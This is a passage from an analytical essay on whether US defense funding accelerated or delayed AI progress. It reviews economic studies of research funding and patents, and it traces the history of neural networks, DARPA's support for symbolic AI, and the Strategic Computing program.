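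The correction is rough, because Goolsbee was writing about research policy in general and the wage effect must vary over time. The effect should be largest soon after a budget jumps, before more researchers can be trained. After ten years, higher pay and research grants will have drawn more students into the field. Much of DARPA's university funding for AI paid for doctoral training, which eases the shortage Goolsbee described, whereas hiring established researchers for a two-year project makes it worse.

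### Companies just above and below a cutoff

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the way an agency awards its money makes a difference, which industry averages cannot show. Its data come from an Air Force program that pays small companies to do research. In the program's conventional competitions, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

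Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Government evaluators independently score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money for that competition runs out. The last winner and the first loser are usually about equally good, so if winners do noticeably better than losers right at the cutoff, the award is the most likely reason.

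The comparison would be invalid if evaluators could raise a favored company's score above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of companies just above the cutoff, and companies on either side had similar histories. For 81 percent of applicants, at least one partial score overlapped with scores on the other side of the cutoff, so a single evaluator could not easily decide the outcome. The main analysis covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before. The economists followed them until early 2023.

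Winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and the chance of a patent by 8.9 points. These are large effects for awards of about $50,000. Conventional awards, worth about $150,000, had no positive effect on any of the three outcomes. They seemed to make companies more likely to win further awards from the same program, but the evidence is weak. The size of the open awards' effect is also uncertain. For military contracts, the p-value of 0.019 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 21 points.

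Open competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain the competitions' success. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before entering an open one. Winning an open award still raised these companies' chance of a military contract, by 15 percentage points after adjustments. Conventional awards increased patenting more when the Air Force had described its needs loosely. Both findings suggest that the freedom to propose an idea was itself important.

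Howell and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the prospect of later sales. A small company that wins an open award can show investors that a very large customer is interested in a product it was already developing for private buyers. This fits the finding that research contracts attract private money when a purchase may follow. It also suggests that some of the private money goes toward adapting a technology for the military, which redirects development as much as it speeds it up.

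A regression discontinuity measures an award's effect on the winner, which can be quite different from its effect on all companies combined. Suppose an investor has enough money for one company and picks the one with the Air Force award. The winner gains an investment that the loser would otherwise have had a chance of getting. The comparison shows a large effect, although total investment has not changed. Later military contracts have the same problem if they come out of a fixed budget. Patents are less affected, because one company's patent does not usually prevent another company from inventing something else.

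Nobody can repeat this comparison for DARPA's AI laboratories of the 1960s without a list of rejected applicants, but the Air Force results still offer some guidance. The Air Force used the same review process for both kinds of call, yet one kind had large effects and the other had none, so a single additionality figure for "defense money" would hide that difference. DARPA gave its early AI groups considerable freedom, which makes them more like the winners of the open calls, although they were university laboratories with much larger grants.

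### Effects on the whole economy

Extra research may still do little outside the military. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) looked for effects on the productivity of American business. They used the historical record to classify all the significant changes in the research budgets of five major federal agencies since the Second World War, then tracked innovation and productivity for many years after each one.

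*The Returns to Government R&D* reports that increases in nondefense research raised several measures of innovation and, in the long run, productivity. The December 2025 version estimates the return at 140 to 210 percent, compared with 150 to 300 percent in the first version, from 2023. At 140 percent, an extra dollar of accumulated research adds about $1.40 to output each year. Both ranges apply only to nondefense research, so quoting them as the return on defense research is a mistake.

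Fieldhouse and Mertens found that defense research had no significant effect on productivity, according to ITIF (2024). ITIF's summary attributes this to the long time the public often has to wait for innovations from defense research. Simple correlations show a slightly different pattern. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that nondefense research seems to have a stronger but more delayed link with productivity than defense research. A correlation is weaker evidence than a study of budget changes, for the same reasons that causal effects are hard to identify.

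Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation, since Howell and colleagues say that the vast majority of defense research is unclassified. What the money buys seems at least as important, because a better missile does not make a factory or a bank more productive. AI research was a tiny part of the total, so DARPA's AI grants could have had a large effect on computing that a study of all defense research would not detect. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that the true effect is zero.

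Moretti and colleagues, by contrast, found that the private research prompted by defense money raised productivity. The two results are compatible, because companies may do useful research of their own in response to defense contracts while the weapons development that receives most of the money adds little to civilian productivity.

### Patents in AI

Two studies have looked for the effect of government money in AI itself, and both measure progress with patents. Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, analyzed 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Government bodies owned 929 of the patents they had collected, and another 3,597 acknowledged federal funding. The Navy, Army and Air Force held 63 percent of the government-owned patents, and the Defense Department had supported 46 percent of the federally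 funded ones. The study therefore covers government funding in general, with defense as the largest part.

The usual way to judge a patent is to count how many later patents cite it. Iori and colleagues also wanted to credit indirect influence. Citations link patents into chains that run from the oldest inventions to the newest. A patent's path count is the number of these chains that pass through it, which equals the number of routes leading into it multiplied by the number leading out. A patent with five routes in and four out has a path count of 20. In the 1980s, Bell Laboratories and IBM patented speech recognizers that used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that became the basis of the field. Each patent received fewer than 200 citations in thirty years, but both lie on the main line of development identified by path counts.

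Government-funded patents had path counts 224 percent higher on average than other patents, after adjusting for technology class, the number of claims and inventors, and the patent's position in the citation chains. The difference was greatest at the start of the chains, where a government-funded patent had an estimated path count almost seven times that of a comparable private one, and it disappeared after about 31 steps. When Iori and colleagues paired each government-funded patent with a similar private one, the initial advantage was larger than in the first estimate but disappeared after about 19 steps. In both analyses, government funding was associated with more influence early in the chains. Each step is a citation link, so neither number can be read as years.

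The same patents tended to receive fewer direct citations than others in the matched and instrumental comparisons. Iori and colleagues see this as proof that citation counts miss long-term influence, but path counts may also be higher for patents in crowded areas. The number of routes multiplies each time the network branches, so a modest patent that leads into a dense part of the network can have a very high count. Speech recognition is the densest part of this network and has a long history of defense funding. Iori and colleagues checked whether government-funded patents merely inherit high counts from the patents before them. They still found an advantage of 244 percent when they counted only the routes leading out, but those routes also multiply in crowded areas.

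The 224 percent difference in path count between government-funded and private patents is small relative to how much path counts vary. On the natural-log scale the analysis uses, the difference is 1.18, while the variation that remains among patents after all the adjustments has a standard deviation of 7.3, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,500 in path count. If that variation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen government-funded patent has a higher path count than a similar private patent about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The average difference is statistically clear because there are so many patents, but government funding is a weak predictor of how influential any one patent became.

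Iori and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that governments had simply picked the most promising areas. Their instrument, following Moretti and colleagues, was the predicted number of defense-related patents in each technology class in the previous year. Using it raised the estimated effect of government funding from 1.18 log units to 45.9. An effect of that size would multiply a patent's path count by about 9 × 10¹⁹, putting the patent on more paths than the 3.2 × 10¹⁹ in the whole network.

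An instrumental estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on funding, which suggests what went wrong. For example, if a technology class with more defense patents is one percentage point more likely to receive government funding and has path counts 0.46 log units higher, the estimate is 0.46 divided by 0.01, or 46. This is correct only if the whole 0.46 comes from the extra funding. If classes with many defense patents are also older or more crowded, most of the 0.46 has nothing to do with funding, and the division magnifies the error a hundredfold. Iori and colleagues' tests show that the instrument predicts funding, but they cannot show that it affects path counts only through funding. The estimate is therefore no evidence that the original 224 percent is causal, even though both numbers are positive.

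Evgenidis and colleagues studied public research spending in European regions from 2003 to 2021. Their instrument multiplies national defense research spending by the share of a region's workers who had public sector jobs in 2002. When a country's defense research spending rises, regions with a larger share of public sector workers should receive more of the money. They found that 1 percent more public research spending led to 0.27 percent more AI patents per person the following year, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.13 to 0.41. Without the instrument, the estimate was 0.05 percent.

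Evgenidis and colleagues think that the simple estimate is too low because of errors in the regional spending data. This is plausible because up to a third of the figures for some regions are interpolated. The instrument may also capture the effects of other national programs that grow at the same time as defense research. Regions with many public employees include capitals with large universities and ministries, which may benefit from those programs. Adjusting for total government spending hardly changes the estimate, which partly eases this concern, but the adjustment cannot separate one program from another.

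The 0.27 figure covers all public research, and defense budgets serve only to isolate its causal effect. Evgenidis and colleagues estimate that 1 percent more defense research is associated with 0.43 percent more public research in a region. Multiplying the two figures suggests that a 10 percent rise in defense research would produce only about 1.2 percent more AI patents.

The effect was also of borderline statistical significance from 2003 to 2014 and became clear only from 2015. This can be consistent with Iori and colleagues' finding that government funding mattered most at the beginning, because the American study measures where a patent sits in a chain of inventions, while the European study counts patents. Public money could matter most for the foundations of a technology and still produce the most patents later, when companies are rushing to file them.

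### The limits of patents

Counting AI patents requires a definition of AI. Evgenidis and colleagues trained a program on 2,064 patents they had labeled by hand, about half of them as AI, and then used it to classify the rest. It labeled 208,634 European patents from 2003 to 2021 as AI, 15 percent of the total. That is nearly twice as many as Iori and colleagues found in the United States over more than twice as many years. The most informative words for the program were "method", "data" and "image". Under such a broad definition, a new way of processing photographs can count as much as a system that learns to read.

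Patent counts can also mislead when a funder encourages risky work. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues followed inventors in 42 countries before and after their governments adopted national AI policies. Compared with inventors in countries without such policies, these inventors produced more AI patents that were unlike other patents of the time, but fewer patents overall, with fewer citations on average. Their output began to recover only after about three years. Novel patents were more likely than others both to become breakthroughs and to receive no citations. In the United States, government-funded AI patents were more novel, and most did not lead to breakthroughs.

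This is good evidence of redirection, although it covers civilian policies as well as military ones. It may also explain why the government-funded patents that Iori and colleagues studied had fewer direct citations. Researchers who stopped after two years would conclude that the policies had slowed AI down, while those who counted only novel patents would conclude the opposite. Neither result would show whether any of the inventions made a new capability possible.

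Patents are hardly any use for studying the first decades of AI. Iori and colleagues' main data begin in 1976, twenty years after the Logic Theorist, and federal contractors have had to disclose government support in their patents only since 1980. University researchers often publish new methods without patenting them, so DARPA's funding for that work would appear in the patent record only through later inventions, if at all.

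### Why none of these studies gives a date

Private spending, contracts, productivity and patents can all increase without changing the date a capability arrives. If a region files 2.7 percent more AI patents after a 10 percent increase in public research, the extra patents may be variations on methods that everyone already has. To estimate how much sooner a capability arrived because of them, we would need to know how much each one contributed to it and whether a lack of ideas was limiting progress.

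Better measures of performance would not solve the problem, because these methods compare people who learn from one another. Suppose a company wins a defense award and builds the first machine that can do some task in 2020. A losing applicant reads about the machine and builds its own in 2021. Comparing the two gives an effect of one year. But if nobody would have built the machine until 2026 without the award, the award brought the capability forward by six years. Now suppose instead that a third company, which never applied, would have built the machine in 2020 anyway. The comparison still gives one year, but the award had no effect on when the machine was first built.

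Studies of regions or industries over time have the same difficulty. Evgenidis and colleagues adjust for whatever happens everywhere in a given year, so that a worldwide AI boom is not mistaken for the effect of one region's budget. This adjustment is necessary, but it also removes the benefit of any idea that spreads quickly to every region. Ideas that change when the whole world gets a capability are likely to spread this way. The comparison therefore misses more of a defense-funded discovery's effect the more completely the discovery is shared.

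## Neural networks: how funders chose between approaches

Evidence about dates has to come from the history of particular technologies instead. Neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI systems, are the best-known case in which defense money supposedly slowed AI down. The Navy paid for the first famous neural network in the late 1950s. DARPA then put far more money into a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to rules that people write. Neural networks became the dominant method only after 2012.

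A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Nobody writes rules for the task. Instead, people show the network examples and adjust the weights when it gives a wrong answer. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957, learns by a simple rule:

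Change in weight = η × (correct output − actual output) × input

Inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, and η is a small step such as 0.1. Suppose a unit with a threshold of 0.5 has two active inputs, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The total is 0.3, so the unit does not fire. If it should have fired, the rule raises both weights by 0.1, the total reaches 0.5, and the unit fires the next time it receives those inputs. In 1960 Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds suitable weights after a finite number of corrections if such weights exist.

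### The Navy's machine

ONR paid for the Mark 1 perceptron, which Rosenblatt's team built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. The machine filled a room and had 400 light sensors and 512 adjustable weights, each a dial turned by its own electric motor.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the people involved. ONR announced the perceptron project in July 1958 with a simulation on an IBM computer. The simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field and got 97 out of 100 correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." But the perceptron sorted pictures by how much they overlapped on its sensors, and Rosenblatt acknowledged that it could not recognize a square on the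 left and a square on the right as the same shape.

Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that the office had $40,000 to $50,000 to offer in the 1960s, while DARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. MIT's Project MAC, which DARPA funded, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). That is roughly $770,000 a year, at least 15 times Denicoff's figure for ONR, and MIT was only one of DARPA's centers. Olazaran cites an estimate that DARPA provided about 75 percent of all American AI funding from 1964 to 1974.

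The gap may have been smaller than this. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, recalled grants of "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year". Rosenblatt also worked on memory in rats and on detecting planets around other stars, so O'Brien may have been counting money for other projects. Either way, Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had tried and failed to get more money for perceptrons well before the end of the decade. Neither DARPA nor NSF, the main civilian alternative, funded him.

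### How the approach lost its support

By the mid-1960s, the three main American groups were all stuck because a perceptron has only one layer of adjustable weights and nobody knew a good way to train more. Rosenblatt kept trying. Bernard Widrow at Stanford University, who had independently developed a similar learning rule in 1960, turned to antennas and telephone lines. Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money for its neural network project in 1966, and the same researchers started building Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic AI.

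Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, their mathematical critique, in 1969. For example, suppose a unit should fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Either input alone must make it fire, so each weight must be at least as large as the threshold. The threshold must be above zero, or the unit would fire with no input. But then the two weights together exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Training can't fix this because no suitable weights exist. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" was that research on such networks would be sterile, but they left the question for others to settle.

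Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons* partly because of concerns about funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had thought the approach was wasting funds and effort. The book appeared too late to have caused the first loss of support, because SRI's project had ended three years earlier. But Minsky had been making similar arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, so his criticism may have influenced sponsors long before he published it.

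Rosenblatt spent these years on Tobermory, a perceptron that he hoped would see, hear and speak. O'Brien said that Rosenblatt lost most of his remaining funding after Congress required military research to show direct military relevance, a change that affected much of university science. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

### Who paid for the revival

Interest returned in the 1980s, when researchers found ways to train networks with more than one layer. The most useful was backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Each weight then changes slightly to reduce the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in 1986.

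They thanked ONR and the private System Development Foundation for their support. The foundation's money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which RAND had spun off in 1957, so even the private funding came indirectly from Cold War defense spending.

DARPA became involved after the revival of neural networks had begun. Its study of the field started in October 1987, a few months after a conference in San Diego drew up to 2,000 people. The final report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), cites growing interest in the United States, Europe and Japan as a reason for commissioning the study. The research community grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988, according to a count cited by Olazaran, and Popular Science's *From the archives* reports that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks by the end of the decade.

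The study led to a proposal for a $390 million program over eight years, or about $49 million a year. In November 1988, DARPA said it would start by spending $33 million over 17 months and then decide whether to continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That is about $23 million a year, less than half the proposed rate. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described the plan as a two-year "seed grant" program.

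The program ran for eight years, according to *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020). It tested neural networks on speech and sonar signals and paid for specialized chips, which ordinary processors soon overtook. Theoretical work in the same period led to the support vector machine, a statistical method with a firmer mathematical basis than neural networks. In the 1990s, this and other statistical methods displaced neural networks again, for reasons that had little to do with symbolic AI. Some of the work continued at companies such as AT&T, which developed a network for reading handwritten characters. Its layered design closely resembles that of later image-recognition systems.

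### Canada, DARPA and the result of 2012

Hinton had left the United States for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to take Pentagon money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported his move. In 2004 it started a program, which he led, that brought together researchers who still believed in neural networks, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Two years later Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers, an approach that became known as deep learning.

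DARPA began a deep learning program in 2009. Alspector and Dietterich say that this investment "bore fruit after the 2012 ImageNet result", when deep learning spread to many applications. Although they wrote with DARPA's support, they do not say that the agency paid for the ImageNet result.

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and teams competed every year to identify the objects in them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with a deep network. Given five guesses per picture, it was wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Canada's research council, Google and Microsoft were funding closely related work by the Toronto group that year. The researchers who built ImageNet had grants from NSF and technology companies, and the winning team used ordinary graphics cards made for video games. Without DARPA's program,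 the 2012 network would probably have appeared in the same year, although fewer American laboratories might have been ready to build on it.

### The case for a delay

Olazaran does not estimate how much time was lost, but his history supplies much of the evidence for the claim that defense patrons held neural networks back. The claim has five steps:

1. DARPA supplied most of the money for AI and chose the symbolic approach.
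2. This choice drew money, people and computers away from neural networks.
3. The evidence available in the 1960s did not justify giving up on them.
4. With more support, researchers would have learned to train several layers much sooner.
5. Useful systems would then also have arrived sooner.

There is good evidence that DARPA preferred symbolic AI. MIT Lincoln Laboratory states that DARPA "largely abandoned" neural networks in favor of symbolic methods, but Denicoff's account suggests that the agency had never supported them, at least in Rosenblatt's case.

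It is less clear that the money would otherwise have gone to neural networks. ONR knew Rosenblatt's work best and did not want to expand it. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's grant, told Olazaran that a larger machine "would have been pointless". Denicoff doubted that more money would necessarily have brought more progress, because in his experience a program produced most of its good ideas within a few years. Both men were defending their own office's decisions, but NSF had also turned Rosenblatt down. If DARPA had never funded AI, symbolic AI would have had much less money, and little of the difference would have gone to neural networks.

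SRI's researchers moved from neural networks to symbolic AI, which is a clear case of redirection, although their neural network money had run out before they moved. Olazaran writes that symbolic researchers at DARPA's centers monopolized access to computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. This gave young scientists who wanted a powerful machine a strong reason to choose symbolic AI.

It is hard to judge from Olazaran's history whether the evidence justified giving up on neural networks, because of the theory behind it. He holds that a scientific position looks technically superior because it has won, so its superiority cannot explain why it won. This helps him notice gaps in the victors' reasoning. For instance, he shows that many people took Minsky and Papert's proofs as a verdict on the whole field, though the proofs covered only one layer of adjustable weights. But the theory leaves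 little room for the possibility that funders stopped paying because the method was not working. Three capable groups had failed to train larger networks by the mid-1960s, and a sponsor could reasonably have counted that against the approach.

The mathematics needed for the missing training method already existed. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in a Harvard thesis in 1974, but hardly anyone noticed. When several groups arrived at similar ideas in the mid-1980s, many more people were ready to use them. The chance-discovery model gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a larger field might have reached this point. If the average wait was the 17 years from *Perceptrons* to 1986, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of effort (λ = 0.5), twice as many researchers would have saved about five years, and four times as many would have saved eight and a half.

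### What the computers could have done

The usual reply is that slow computers would have held neural networks back whatever the funders did. Alspector and Dietterich write that deep networks eluded earlier researchers largely because the necessary computing power did not exist. A reader commenting on the online essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that early computers were affordable because they used one small processor over and over, whereas a special-purpose machine with separate circuits for every connection would have needed far too much silicon.

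The 2012 network provides numbers for checking this argument. It had 60 million weights, and training took about 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures. Classifying one picture takes roughly 700 million steps, each a multiplication and an addition, and learning from it takes about three times as many. Training therefore needed about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ steps. The table shows how long this would have taken on earlier machines, using MIT Lincoln Laboratory's speeds for 1988.

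| Machine | Steps per second | Time to train the 2012 network |
|---|---|---|
| CDC 7600, the leading supercomputer of 1970 | about 5 million | 1,400 years |
| Typical research equipment, 1988 | 10 million | 700 years |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer, 1988 | 50 million | 140 years |
| MX-1/16, experimental, 1988 (projected speed) | 120 million | 60 years |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | about 480 billion | 5 to 6 days |

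The training would have taken six years even at ten times the speed projected for the MX-1/16, which is close to the theoretical limit of the largest Cray of 1990. The Cray in the table also had enough memory for only 2 million connections. No one in 1970 or 1990 could have collected a million labeled photographs from the internet. No plausible change in funding would have produced the 2012 result in either year.

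NETtalk, a smaller network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986, learned to read English text aloud. It had about 18,000 weights and trained in roughly 12 hours on a VAX minicomputer. It pronounced its training text with 95 percent accuracy and new text from the same speaker with 78 percent. The CDC 7600 was considerably faster than a VAX, so a laboratory with enough money could have trained NETtalk in 1970 if anyone had known how. Rosenblatt could not have bought a CDC 7600 with ONR's grants, but DARPA could have paid for time on one.

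The study also gives some support to the view that the field was short of money. MIT Lincoln Laboratory heard about 77 applications of neural networks and found that existing ones needed much less computing power than was already available. Researchers had built most of them on cheap personal computers, without dedicated funding. Only four of the 11 systems the study examined closely were in regular use. One of those four descended from Widrow's work of the 1960s and stabilized voice signals on nearly all long-distance telephone lines.

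The same report warns that a lack of better hardware was limiting more important applications. The two findings are compatible, because small networks needed money and large ones needed faster machines. Both also supported the case for a new DARPA program, and Widrow, who directed the study, had an obvious interest in the field. The study was also too optimistic about hardware. It predicted that new chips would reach about a trillion steps per second within five or six years, roughly twice the speed the 2012 network used 24 years later.

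Lack of computing power is a weaker explanation for the years just before 2012. The two graphics cards cost little more than $1,000. If an ordinary PC of about 2004 could perform a billion steps per second, two hundred of them could have trained the same network in about two weeks, provided programmers had found a way to use them all efficiently at once. DARPA, NSF or any large technology company could easily have afforded that. By then the bottlenecks were the lack of a large enough set of labeled pictures and of a sponsor who thought the experiment was worth trying. But the sponsors of 2004 had mostly turned to statistical methods that worked better on the problems of the day, so DARPA's choice in the 1960s doesn't fully explain their lack of interest.

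### Estimating the effect

Other people were working on similar ideas throughout. W. K. Taylor built a pattern-recognition machine with comparable hardware at University College London in 1959, so something like the perceptron would probably have appeared within a few years without ONR. Widrow developed his learning rule independently, but this is weaker evidence because his research also had military sponsors. Later, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan developed neural network theory outside the American funding system. Kunihiko Fukushima, at Japan's public broadcaster, designed a vision network around 1980 that resembles modern ones. Their sponsors did not have to follow DARPA's preferences, yet none of them produced a practical system long before the Americans did. That suggests the problem was hard for everyone, although these groups were small and symbolic AI was prestigious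 abroad too.

The evidence from the period after American funding shrank is also mixed. Progress slowed, as the delay claim predicts, but it did not stop. When training methods improved in the 1980s, hundreds of people joined the field before DARPA offered them any funding.

The ranges in the table are judgments based on this evidence, not measurements. The delay column compares actual history with a world in which DARPA divided its AI money evenly between the two approaches from the early 1960s. The acceleration column gives estimates of how much later each capability would have arrived if defense agencies had never funded neural networks.

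| Capability | Delay from favoring symbolic AI | Acceleration from defense money for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained networks such as NETtalk (1986) | 0 to 10 years, probably about 4 | 0 to 5 years, probably about 2 |
| Image recognition at the level of 2012 | 0 to 4 years, probably under 1 | 0 to 2 years, probably under 1 |

For small networks, the upper limit on the delay is based on how early the mathematics and the fastest computers were ready. The best guess is lower because extra money might have gone to larger single-layer perceptrons, which Rosenblatt's sponsors had good reason to doubt. The acceleration comes mainly from ONR, which supported Rosenblatt at the beginning and Rumelhart and Hinton in 1986. The delay DARPA caused would look smaller if the comparison were with DARPA staying out of AI, rather than dividing its money between approaches, because no other American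 sponsor seemed eager to spend much more on neural networks.

Both effects are much smaller for image recognition, because the main design existed long before anyone could use it at full scale. LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T published a mature version of their character-reading network in 1998, and the winning network of 2012 was similar in many ways but much larger. If the design had been ready in 1990, researchers would mostly have had to wait longer for powerful enough computers and enough pictures. A delay of up to four years is still possible, because a larger and more confident field in the 2000s might have assembled the data and tried the experiment sooner.

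## What happened when defense AI budgets rose and fell

Sponsors turned away from neural networks partly because the networks were not working, so the effect of losing money is hard to separate from the difficulty of the problem. A sudden change in the whole budget can be better evidence if it happened for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. In 1969 Congress restricted military research because of anger over the Vietnam War, and in 1983 DARPA won a large increase partly because of fears about Japan and the Soviet Union. If defense money set the pace of AI, progress should have slowed after the first change and sped up after the second.

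### The cuts of the 1970s

The Mansfield amendment of 1969, which Senator Mike Mansfield attached to a defense bill, allowed the Defense Department to support only research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, especially NSF, to pay for basic science. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI program of the 1980s, Congress repealed the amendment the next year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

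At first the amendment changed the paperwork more than the research. Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, had to defend AI to Congress by stressing its possible uses. But *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) points out that DARPA found additional money for applications and that Roberts recalled no cut in his basic research budget. The National Research Council also found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. The amendment's cause made it suitable as a natural experiment, but it changed AI funding too little to reveal much about the effects of funding.

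Serious pressure on AI research funding began in 1975, when George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, became DARPA's director and demanded practical goals and dated milestones for every project. In the early 1970s, the agency's computing office had spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied research. Under Heilmeier those shares roughly reversed, while the total stayed flat during high inflation. DARPA drastically cut its speech research and moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, the builder of the robot Shakey. But much of what researchers remember as a cut was a shift of money to other projects, some of it to a simulated Navy command center and to computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI.

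Other funders replaced only part of the loss. NSF took over several of the Defense Department's basic programs in computer science, but total federal support for mathematics and computer science, adjusted for inflation, did not return to its 1967 level until the early 1980s. Companies were spending much more, and the federal share of American computer research fell from half in 1965 to about 15 percent in 1979. But few companies were studying how machines might reason or see.

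The steady-progress formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. If basic research fell from 60 to 40 percent of a flat budget, its funding fell by a third, or by about 55 percent in real terms, because prices rose by nearly half between 1974 and 1979. If DARPA had been paying for three-quarters of American AI research, as in the estimate Olazaran cites, and nobody replaced the lost money, total basic effort would have fallen by 41 percent. With λ at 0.5, five years at that level would delay later work by about 14 months. If other funders replaced half the loss, the delay would be about six months. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that AI's budget changed in line with the rest of the office's and that applied projects contributed nothing to later progress.

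The research record is consistent with a small delay. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, between 1972 and 1980. DARPA itself started a computer vision program in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s, companies were selling software based on MYCIN's methods. But much of this work began before Heilmeier arrived, so it can't show that the cuts did no harm.

### A civilian funder loses patience

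Britain is a useful comparison because its main funder of AI was civilian. In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council. Lighthill, who had no background in AI, argued that its successes belonged to older disciplines, and he was especially harsh about robotics. British AI research then shrank to a few universities, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983 with the Alvey program, a response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

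A civilian council and a military agency therefore cut robotics funding at about the same time. This suggests that disappointing results partly caused both cuts, and that some American funding would have disappeared even under a civilian agency. It also makes it less likely that other sponsors would fully replace the lost funding. Others may step in when one sponsor leaves for its own reasons, but disappointing results can drive all of them away together, which keeps additionality close to 1.

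The two countries were not independent cases, because Lighthill's criticism prompted the Defense Department to set up its own panel on DARPA's AI work. The panel raised some of the same doubts before Heilmeier became director. People who were there disagree about how much this mattered. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that the British report "didn't affect this country."

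### The plan for Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979, made a bigger budget a condition of accepting the job. By 1982 the office's budget had risen to $82 million. Kahn then proposed a much larger program, which became Strategic Computing. DARPA's accounts show that the program spent $1,000,417,775.68 between fiscal 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman obtained this total through a freedom of information request. DARPA had commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, and they never got full access to its files.

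Kahn pictured the program as a pyramid. Better chips would allow engineers to build parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Those computers would run general AI software for seeing, understanding language and reasoning, and the software would make military applications possible. Kahn wanted to strengthen the lower levels and see which applications emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought that Congress would pay only for specific products, and that working toward them would advance the underlying technology. The published plan combined both ideas and promised three applications on a fixed schedule: an assistant for fighter pilots, a planning system for naval commanders and an autonomous land vehicle for the Army.

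The table summarizes how each part turned out, based mainly on Roland and Shiman's account.

| Part | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MOSIS chip service | Quick, cheap experimental chips | Heavy use by universities |
| Parallel computers | Thousands of processors working together | Working machines on sale, but hard to program |
| Expert systems | One general tool for many subjects | Useful specialized systems, no general tool |
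| Computer vision | A general ability to interpret scenes | Progress on particular tasks only |
| Speech and language | Large vocabularies and questions in plain English | Goals met or exceeded |
| Pilot's Associate | Advice for pilots in flight | Useful components before cancellation |
| Battle management | Planning for the Pacific Fleet | Two planning systems for the Navy |
| Autonomous land vehicle | Driving without a human | Cancellation before reaching its goals |

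Strategic Computing raised federal AI spending quickly. The figures in the next table are in millions of dollars and come from the National Research Council. The program's column appears to include chips and computers as well as AI software.

| Year | Strategic Computing | Other federal AI funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 57 | 106 |
| 1985 | 63 | 94 | 157 |
| 1986 | 116 | 136 | 252 |
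| 1987 | 92 | 165 | 257 |
| 1988 | 115 | 159 | 274 |

As the program grew, federal spending on basic AI research outside the Defense Department rose from $12 million to $35 million. This is evidence that defense funding did not crowd out funding from other agencies, but it does not prove that defense funding caused the increase, because the same alarm about Japan may have raised every agency's budget.

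Private investors also put a lot of money into companies that sold expert systems and Lisp computers. Cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others soon destroyed the market for Lisp computers. For a few years, each dollar of defense funding probably raised total AI spending by more than a dollar, but some of the extra money bought machines that didn't lead to further progress.

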